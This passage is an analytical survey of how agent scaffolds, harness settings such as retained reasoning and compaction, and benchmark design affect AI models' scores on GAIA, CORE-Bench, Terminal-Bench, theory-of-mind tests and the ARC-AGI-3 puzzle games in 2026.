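One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one call to the model writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third checks the answer and can trigger more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, one call writes a plan without using tools and a new call carries it out, with no final check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Level 2, excluding runs cut short by a software fault.

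| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold than with ReAct. With ReAct it trailed GPT-5.5 by about 21 points, and with planner-actor-rater it led by 6. Someone who saw the results for only one scaffold could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better at questions like these.

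The 28-point difference does not measure planning alone, because the ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of the others' search tool and had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores in them differed by only 1.3 points.

The software fault also affects the size of the gap. Partway through the test, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published client software could not read. The fault ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, Opus 4.7's gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. Counting them as failures is harsh, but leaving them out may be too generous, because Starace links the fault to runs in which compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context, and those were probably longer runs on harder questions. A fair figure therefore probably lies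 between 14 and 28 points.

Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering but switched reasoning off in every run to control costs. Reasoning models often plan without being asked, so a scaffold with a planning step may have partly replaced the planning they lost. Similarly, when Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of their scaffolds, but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two. The GAIA results may therefore overstate what planning scaffolds add to models as people normally use them.

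### Scores at a fixed cost

A scaffold can also change how much a result costs. In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues published *Just a Wrapper?*, which analyzed 18 models on eight benchmarks using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL usually runs models in both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In some cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

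To compare scaffolds with models, Gundlach and colleagues converted each score p to log(p/(1 − p)). This gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 94 to 95 per cent counts nearly five times as much as one from 50 to 51. They predicted the converted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52 per cent of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

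That result is biased towards scaffolds for two reasons. Better models often cost more per token, so holding cost constant probably removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could fit a scaffold's effect to that benchmark alone, whereas it had to fit a single effect for each model across all eight. The analysis still shows that the choice of scaffold can greatly change what a user gets for a given price.

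*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Picking the best scaffold raised scores about as much as picking the best model. Some scaffolds also worked better with particular models.

*Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the same benchmark, suggests that some of that effect comes from time limits. It reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and corrects them in version 2.1. On the corrected version, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to another scaffold, terminus-2, lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Giving the models more time for each task closed the gap.

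An inefficient scaffold gets a low score when a test has a tight limit, but with a generous limit it may score normally and just cost much more to run. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

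Liu and Han found that even the difference in cost depended on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 tasks in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode. That difference could be chance, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost of an attempt differed by less than 10 per cent across all three scaffolds. A lighter scaffold isn't always cheaper. Mini-SWE-agent has the shortest instructions but used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the growing history.

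### Interaction between model and scaffold

The clearest case of a scaffold that suits one model and not another comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The HAL team built a scaffold called CORE-Agent for this benchmark. In December 2025 the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent in CORE-Agent and 78 per cent in Claude Code. With the earlier Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent scored almost 10 points higher than Claude Code.

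| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 | about −9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |

(The team later corrected its grading and raised the 78 to 95. The earlier figure is the better one to set against 42, because the corrections came from checking Opus 4.5's answers in Claude Code.)

If the scaffold had the same effect on every model, both rows would show the same change. *Interaction* is the extent to which they don't. For two models and two scaffolds, with y_ms as the score of model m in scaffold s, it is

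(y_22 − y_21) − (y_12 − y_11)

On CORE-Bench, Claude Code raised one model's score by 36 points and lowered the other's by 9, a difference of 45 points. The average effect, a gain of 13.5 points, doesn't describe either model. Which of the two scaffolds is better depends on the model, and the ranking of the models also depends on the scaffold.

Interaction also makes "how much the scaffold matters" ambiguous. *MedicalHarness (2026)* divides the variation in a set of scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. Applying that method to the four scores in the table attributes about 21 per cent of the variation to the model, 21 per cent to the scaffold and 58 per cent to the interaction. (With no repeated runs, the last figure includes chance.) *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share:

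scaffold's share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

where SS_H is the variation between scaffold averages, SS_MH is the interaction and SS_T is the total. By this formula, the scaffold's share is 79 per cent. An analyst who left out the interaction would report 21 per cent from the same four scores.

Exgentic, a comparison by Bandel and colleagues at IBM, is the source of a widely repeated claim that models explain 28.2 per cent of the variation in agents' performance and scaffolds explain 0.6 per cent. Together they account for only 28.8 per cent, so most of the variation came from something else, which could include differences between benchmarks, chance, and scaffolds that help some models and hurt others. A personal blog post, *The Scaffolding Myth (2026)*, nevertheless takes the figures to mean that scaffolds add almost nothing on new tasks.

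*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents (2026)* gives a more careful account of the same work. Bandel and colleagues ran five scaffolds with five models on six benchmarks, using general adapters and without customising any scaffold for a benchmark. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the scaffold did, but the scaffold still mattered for a given model. The 0.6 per cent is therefore evidence that none of these general scaffolds was much better than the others on average. It doesn't show that scaffolds make no difference to a particular model, or that one built for a particular task wouldn't help.

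*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index (2026)* gives another average that can mislead in this way. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, it estimates a gap of 45.1 points between the best and worst models and 8.7 points between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Its formula has no interaction term, so it gives each scaffold the same effect on every model. The ratio of about five to one also depends on which models were tested, since including one very weak model would widen the gap between models.

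### Baselines, tasks and training

The measured gain from a scaffold also depends on the scaffold it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues measured every scaffold against HAL's general scaffold, and they note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked very impressive against a baseline without tools. METR compared the products with scaffolds that already worked well for each model, which left less room for improvement.

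A scaffold can look weak because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A scaffold can also score well because it gives the model access to the answer. Liu and Han allowed web access at first, and in 71 per cent of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

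Designers can also overfit a scaffold to a benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution (2026)* examines scaffolds that software had improved by trying out changes. On average, 54 per cent of the gain came from fitting the questions used to test those changes, and another 14 per cent from using more computation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that specialist scaffolds on a leaderboard may have a similar problem.

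The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) summarises a comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode across ten models. More capable models gained less from the scaffold when they repaired reported software problems, but gained more on open-ended work in software projects. SWE-bench consists of reported problems to repair, so small scaffold effects there may not carry over to open-ended work.

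Developers can also train a model inside a particular scaffold. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* tests this in ALFWorld, the household text game that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct. The scaffold used during training affected how well the agents later did on both familiar and changed tasks. Adding a scaffold only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. Liu and Han cite a related finding that models trained on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

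The HAL team offers two possible explanations for the CORE-Bench result. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's test gives some support to the second explanation, because a model that depended on Claude Code should have done worse in a plain loop, and Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop. However, METR used different tasks, so its test doesn't settle the matter.

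### Do stronger models gain less?

The bridge position predicts that a scaffold which makes up for a model's weaknesses will help less as models improve. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, seem to confirm this. They had one model, the builder, write a scaffold for another, the target, to use in answering questions about what people in a story believe or want, such as whether someone who didn't see a change knows about it. The builder could test its scaffold on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900.

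Five builders each wrote three scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and three for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the four tests.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50 | 89 | 49 | 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 | 70 | 75 | 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 | 71 | 98 | 96 |
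| Average | 48.8 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 87.1 |

The weaker model gained 26.2 points and the stronger one 11.0. Qian and colleagues attribute this to headroom, the gap between a model's score and a perfect one. On BigToM, where both models started at about 50 per cent, the stronger one gained slightly more. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a model that already scores 98 per cent can't gain more than 2 points. The scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's errors, 51 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's and 46 per cent of Gemini's.

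However, the scaffolds lowered the score of Gemini, the stronger model, in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. This supports the bridge position more strongly than Gemini's smaller average gain does, because limited headroom alone could explain a smaller gain but not a loss.

Many of these scaffolds also did the target's work by answering questions with fixed rules in code. The more questions a scaffold answered this way, the better it tended to score, and one that answered practically all of them with such rules got 87.9 per cent. With a scaffold that people had designed for these questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9 per cent and Gemini 94.1, which almost eliminated a 27-point difference between them. Such a result reflects the scaffold more than the model inside it. But GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it had built for itself,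 so it could supply some of the missing structure when it had examples to test against.

Before running the GAIA test, Starace predicted that more capable models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds. The Claude models fitted this prediction on Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the most capable of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may leave more ability unused when the task is hard, or that the better models had more room to differ on Level 2.

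But those gaps include the ReAct scaffold, which had different tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, the order Starace predicted. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 4.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 10.9, so the pattern doesn't hold neatly across companies. Starace also hadn't chosen this comparison in advance as the test. Still, it makes the failed prediction much weaker evidence for a lasting barrier than it first appears.

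Whether the effect of scaffolding appears to grow or shrink with model size can depend on which scaffolds an analyst includes. Wang and Huang ran four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. None of the models could reliably meet one scaffold's format requirements, so its score stayed low at every size, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grew as the other scores rose. At the largest size, two of the scaffolds had perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, which narrowed the gap between the good scaffolds. One of the four models also came from a different family, and including it produced a peak in the middle of the size range. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

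The models in these studies differ in size, developer and training as well as in age, so differences between their results may not reflect a trend over time. Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how scaffolds have improved over time. They expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but present this as a personal view.

On CORE-Bench, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent grew from 14 points with Sonnet 4 to 18 with Sonnet 4.5, and from about −9 with Opus 4.1 to +36 with Opus 4.5. This suggests that the choice of scaffold came to matter more. But Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1 did, as one would expect if instructions written for weaker models had started to hinder stronger ones. The bridge position predicts that too. Two pairs of models on one benchmark are too few to distinguish a general trend from a poor match between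 one scaffold and one model.

Liu and Han tested one fixed model across 35 successive releases of a programming scaffold. They report that its score did not improve significantly, while the number of tokens it used nearly doubled. This doesn't show that a newer model would need the scaffold less.

Measuring a trend would require running successive models from the same developer in the same simple and elaborate scaffolds, with equal budgets and repeated runs, on tasks too hard for any of the models to score close to perfect. The tasks would also have to include unfamiliar kinds of work, where proponents of the barrier position expect models to need human-built scaffolding again. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of that prediction than most of the 2026 comparisons, which used programming, command-line work or questions that an agent can answer by searching the web.

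## How scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on the scaffold, 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026 to test whether AI systems can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as people do. The best models scored under 1 per cent at launch, and by September one had reached 99.9 per cent. Better models and a different scaffold both contributed to the rise. ARC Prize tested several models with each scaffold, which helps to separate the two effects.

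### The games and the score

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out what each of these does. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

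Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models through their developers' online services, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Scores on different sets are not comparable, and it isn't clear whether the public or semi-private set is harder. The April paper calls the public games easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy* calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

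The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. The model scores nothing for a level it doesn't complete. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

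Suppose a model completes only the first two of five levels, taking twice as many actions as a person. It earns 25 per cent on each, which gives 5 per cent for the game (3/15 × 25). A model can therefore make some progress and still score very low. If it halved its actions on the same levels, its score would quadruple. In official tests, the software also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The model in the first example would have to stop after about 50 actions and earn nothing.

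### ARC Prize's case for a plain scaffold

ARC Prize told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and should win. The scaffold carried the model's replies forward to later turns but offered no tools. Human testers also started without instructions or tools. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and argues that a system with this ability would not need people to prepare it for each new task. If a designer writes strategies into the scaffold, part of the score measures the designer's intelligence. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

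In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds while looking at only three public games, and then ran the scaffolds on the whole public set. A scaffold from Duke University let the model search the record of its past moves with Python code. The scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with and without the scaffold.

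ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, and the result on TR87 is good evidence for that. It also concluded that success with a handcrafted scaffold does not carry over to unseen games. The evidence for this is weaker, because the scaffold did carry over to one of the two new games. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from.

ARC Prize expects scaffold research to be useful. It predicts that the most general ideas will move into developers' own software and then into the models, as chain of thought eventually did with o1. This prediction is close to the bridge position.

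### From 0.5 to 30 per cent, March to July

At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings and reasoning traces from these two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one key turned a container, and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint. It never realised that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy a target picture. The models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes completed a level without learning the rule they needed for the next one.

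ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models, but memory loss could cause some of them. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea and then returned to the question of which game it was playing, which would be expected if it had no access to its earlier reasoning. Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's failures less well, because that model tended to settle on a wrong theory and keep it.

In June, Opus 4.8 set a new record of about 1.5 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had rewritten the prompt to explicitly invite the model to write down anything it wanted to keep for later turns. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after June come from slightly different tests. The new prompt can't have been enough by itself to produce a high score, since Opus 4.8 still scored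 only 1.5 per cent.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Retained reasoning and compaction

Sol's score puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. After examining some of the attempts, they concluded that the scaffold was making the model forget. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the scaffold did this.

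ARC Prize's scaffold kept the model's visible replies but discarded the private reasoning behind them after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation. If o_t is the grid at turn t and y_t is the visible reply, with its action and any notes, the model's input at turn t was

the last 175,000 characters of (o_1, y_1, o_2, y_2, …, o_t)

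At turn 12, a model might work out that a key rotates a block, that the block has to match a shape in the corner, and that this will take three presses. Its reply contains only the first press. If its private reasoning is then discarded, the input at turn 13 shows the key press and the turned block but not the plan, so the model has to work out the plan again and may come up with a different one. *Retained reasoning* leaves the private reasoning in the input, so the model can continue with its original plan.

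Truncation causes a slower kind of forgetting. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the scaffold had room for about 42 grids. One level of the public game vc33 takes around 50 actions, which means that even an efficient player would lose sight of its first moves before the end. With compaction, the model instead gets a summary of the older turns. If r_t is the private reasoning at turn t, the input with both settings is

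(summary, o_k, r_k, y_k, …, o_t)

where k is the first turn after the summary. A rule that the model discovered on turn 5 can then stay available for the rest of the game, provided the summary includes it.

In OpenAI's tests on the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with ARC Prize's scaffold and 38.3 per cent with both settings on, while writing about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games. Because the score squares efficiency, Sol could have nearly tripled it by using 41 per cent fewer actions on the same levels. But Sol also got further, completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. OpenAI published no separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which helped more.

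The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* wrongly compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with ARC Prize's scaffold. The right baseline for Sol's 38.3 is 13.3, not its semi-private score of 7.8.

### Schema and other scaffolds that simulate the game

Other developers got much higher scores on the public games by having the model write a simulator. In a scaffold called Schema, the model describes the grid as objects and variables. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against recorded moves, and uses it to plan. Schema's announcement, as quoted by a Hacker News user, gives scores of 99 per cent with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

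Both scores benefited from a rule allowing second attempts. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80, Fable 5, another Anthropic model, replayed the game, and the developers kept the higher score. Sol got its second attempt at a higher reasoning setting. Under such a rule, a system that has a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score on each attempt, and otherwise scores zero, will average 99 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). Human testers had only one attempt at each game. The rule also uses the official score to decide which games to repeat, and this kind of selection by a checker can inflate any scaffolded result.

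Studying the public games also makes it easy to raise scores on them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" from April, which scored 95.3 per cent after the foundation put in as much human knowledge as it could. By the end of July, three other scaffolds had reported scores of 99 per cent or more, including 100 per cent for Tycho, by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague. But OpenClaw, a general scaffold that ARC Prize adapted and tested in May with memory and code execution, scored only 5.2 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't show which model each scaffold used, so some of these differences may come from the models.

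Some critics regard a simulator as a way around the test. ARC Prize counts only moves in the real game, so a model can try thousands of sequences in the simulator and then play the shortest one that works, which no human tester could do. Defenders reply that the hard part is discovering the rules from a limited number of real moves, which the model must do first. Both points seem right, since the simulator makes planning much easier, but the model can't write it until it has understood the game. In a comparison of four versions of one agent that used a simulator on the public games, every version scored higher with a stronger model or more reasoning, so the model's own ability still mattered.

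### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds. The *Standard harness* is a plain interface that keeps only the model's visible notes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the semi-private scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

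| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9 per cent. This was widely compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large rise from Sol's 7.8.

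Raising reasoning effort from low to max increased Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. This narrowed the gap between the two from 80 points to 36. More thinking made up for only part of the lost memory, because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can reconstruct just some of it from the visible record, even if it thinks for long enough on each turn. The max run was also the cheapest in the Standard harness, probably because Astra needed fewer moves.

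Astra's score of 35.2 per cent with no private reasoning looks odd because it is twice the score at low effort. Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, it scored worse at low effort because the harness discarded its private reasoning. This is a guess, as ARC Prize does not explain the result, and chance may also have played a part because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

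### Should a general system cope with the plain interface?

ARC Prize believes a future general system should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The interface supplies all the information a player needs, and a model can keep any conclusion by writing it down. Astra did this quite well, inventing a compact notation for each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, its position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. The Standard harness is also the same for every developer's model, and people can read everything it carries forward. In the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning Astra keeps.

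OpenAI argues that discarding a model's reasoning tests it under conditions it was not trained for. Its models are trained to reason privately and to have that reasoning available on the next turn, which is also how they work in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it recommends its own newer interface to developers, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra confirmed that the settings affect scores. Fairness also supports OpenAI's argument, since human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, though they had no notepad. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

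Chollet accepted much of this in July. The Decoder reports that he still rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark but considers general settings that any customer can use "fair game". He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Failing in the Standard harness does not show that a model can't learn the games. Astra learned nearly all of them when it could keep its own reasoning, and the adapter included no information about how to play. It is still reasonable to expect a general system to adapt to an awkward interface, especially in a test of adapting to unfamiliar things.

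### The rise and the gap by November

The next table shows scores over time for two developers' models on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's plain interface. The two latest scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reported on the results the foundation released in December.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4: 0.2% | Opus 4.6: 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5: 0.4% | Opus 4.7: 0.2% |
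| June | | Opus 4.8: 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | Opus 5: 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | Fable 5.2: 81.2% |

Nobody wrote strategies for the games into this scaffold, so the models had to find the rules and goals themselves. The failures on these unfamiliar games mostly went away within eight months while the scaffold stayed almost the same, which counts against the barrier position. In the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

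The games may have become more familiar to the models, however. Developers can generate large numbers of similar games and train on them, and ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to limit this problem, but training on similar games could still have raised the scores. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

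Keeping the models' reasoning still made a large difference in November. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent, and Faisal confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra got this score with the Provider Adapter, 30 points above its Standard score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with the adapter and 49.8 without it, according to Faisal. The results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent without naming the harness. It was presumably the adapter, which would make the gap for Fable 5.2 about 17 points. The ranking also changes with the harness, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Fable 5.2 leads without it.

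The gap between the adapter and Standard scores shows how much a model loses when it has to decide on every turn what it will need later. The gap does not come from knowledge that people have and the model lacks, because the adapter only preserves or summarises what the model has already seen and thought. Part of the gap reflects a lasting need for access to the model's history, which some program must always send. The rest is a weakness in taking notes, which training could reduce. GPT-6.2 Astra's gap was about 7 points smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, but with adapter scores this close to 100, any improvement in the Standard score will shrink the gap.

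### Purpose-built scaffolds on hidden games

ARC Prize's competition on the website Kaggle tested whether scaffolds built for ARC-AGI-3 work on games their designers have never seen, which could not be tested on the public games. Entries had to be open-source and run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. In June the same team had won an interim prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python, a method that ARC Prize likens to the Duke scaffold. Scaffolds designed for this kind of game can evidently work on many new games of the same kind, which ARC Prize had doubted after its early experiment.

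A similar entry scored 75.56 on Kaggle's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how the entry ran an open model with 176 billion weights in the Codex scaffold, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test its ideas about the rules. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files so that it could still use them after its context window filled up. For comparison, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent on ARC Prize's own list in October.

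The whole difference can't be attributed to the scaffold, because the models also differed. Frieder had trained the open model further, partly on recordings of it working in this scaffold. One of the selected entries also switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder found no single component that explained the score, and attributes the result to many choices about design, training and running the model efficiently.

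## Which parts of a scaffold models still need in late 2026

Training can make some parts of a scaffold unnecessary but not others. Suppose a company has an agent write its monthly sales report. The scaffold might include an instruction to plan first, which makes up for a weakness in the model. It might also include the password to the sales database, which gives the agent access, and a note that the company leaves refunds out of its totals, which only the company knows. Finally, it might include a program that checks the totals against the accounts.

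One way to sort the parts is to ask whether a flawless reasoner would still need them. It would plan without a reminder, so better training could in principle make the reminder unnecessary. It would still need the password, and it would have to be told the refund rule, which it couldn't work out by reasoning because another company might sensibly do the opposite. The check is a mixed case because the reasoner would make no mistakes to catch, but the company would still have to check some of its work to learn that it was flawless.

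### Planning steps and resets that Anthropic dropped

The most detailed account of removing scaffolding is by the Anthropic engineer who wrote that every component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do. The engineer's scaffold built whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. At first the generator worked in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished.

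An earlier version also needed *context resets*, in which the scaffold cleared the context window and started a new agent with a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as the window filled, and compaction didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" on that model.

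The engineer first cut the scaffold back all at once, but the results got worse and it was unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one component at a time. When Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer dropped the sprints. In one run without them, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

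The planner and the evaluator stayed in the scaffold. Without the planner, the generator started building straight away and produced applications with fewer features. In the music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator had become a waste of money on easier jobs, but it still helped with jobs at the edge of what the model could do. The evidence is one engineer's judgement of single runs, with no controlled score. It gives limited support to the bridge position on resets and sprints, which two successive models made unnecessary within months.

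### Vercel's deleted tools

The web hosting company Vercel removed even more from d0, an agent that answers its employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* shows code for the old version with 17 tools, including ones for finding tables, planning the query and checking its syntax. The new version has two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs queries. The model can use the shell to search and read the files that describe the company's data.

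| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

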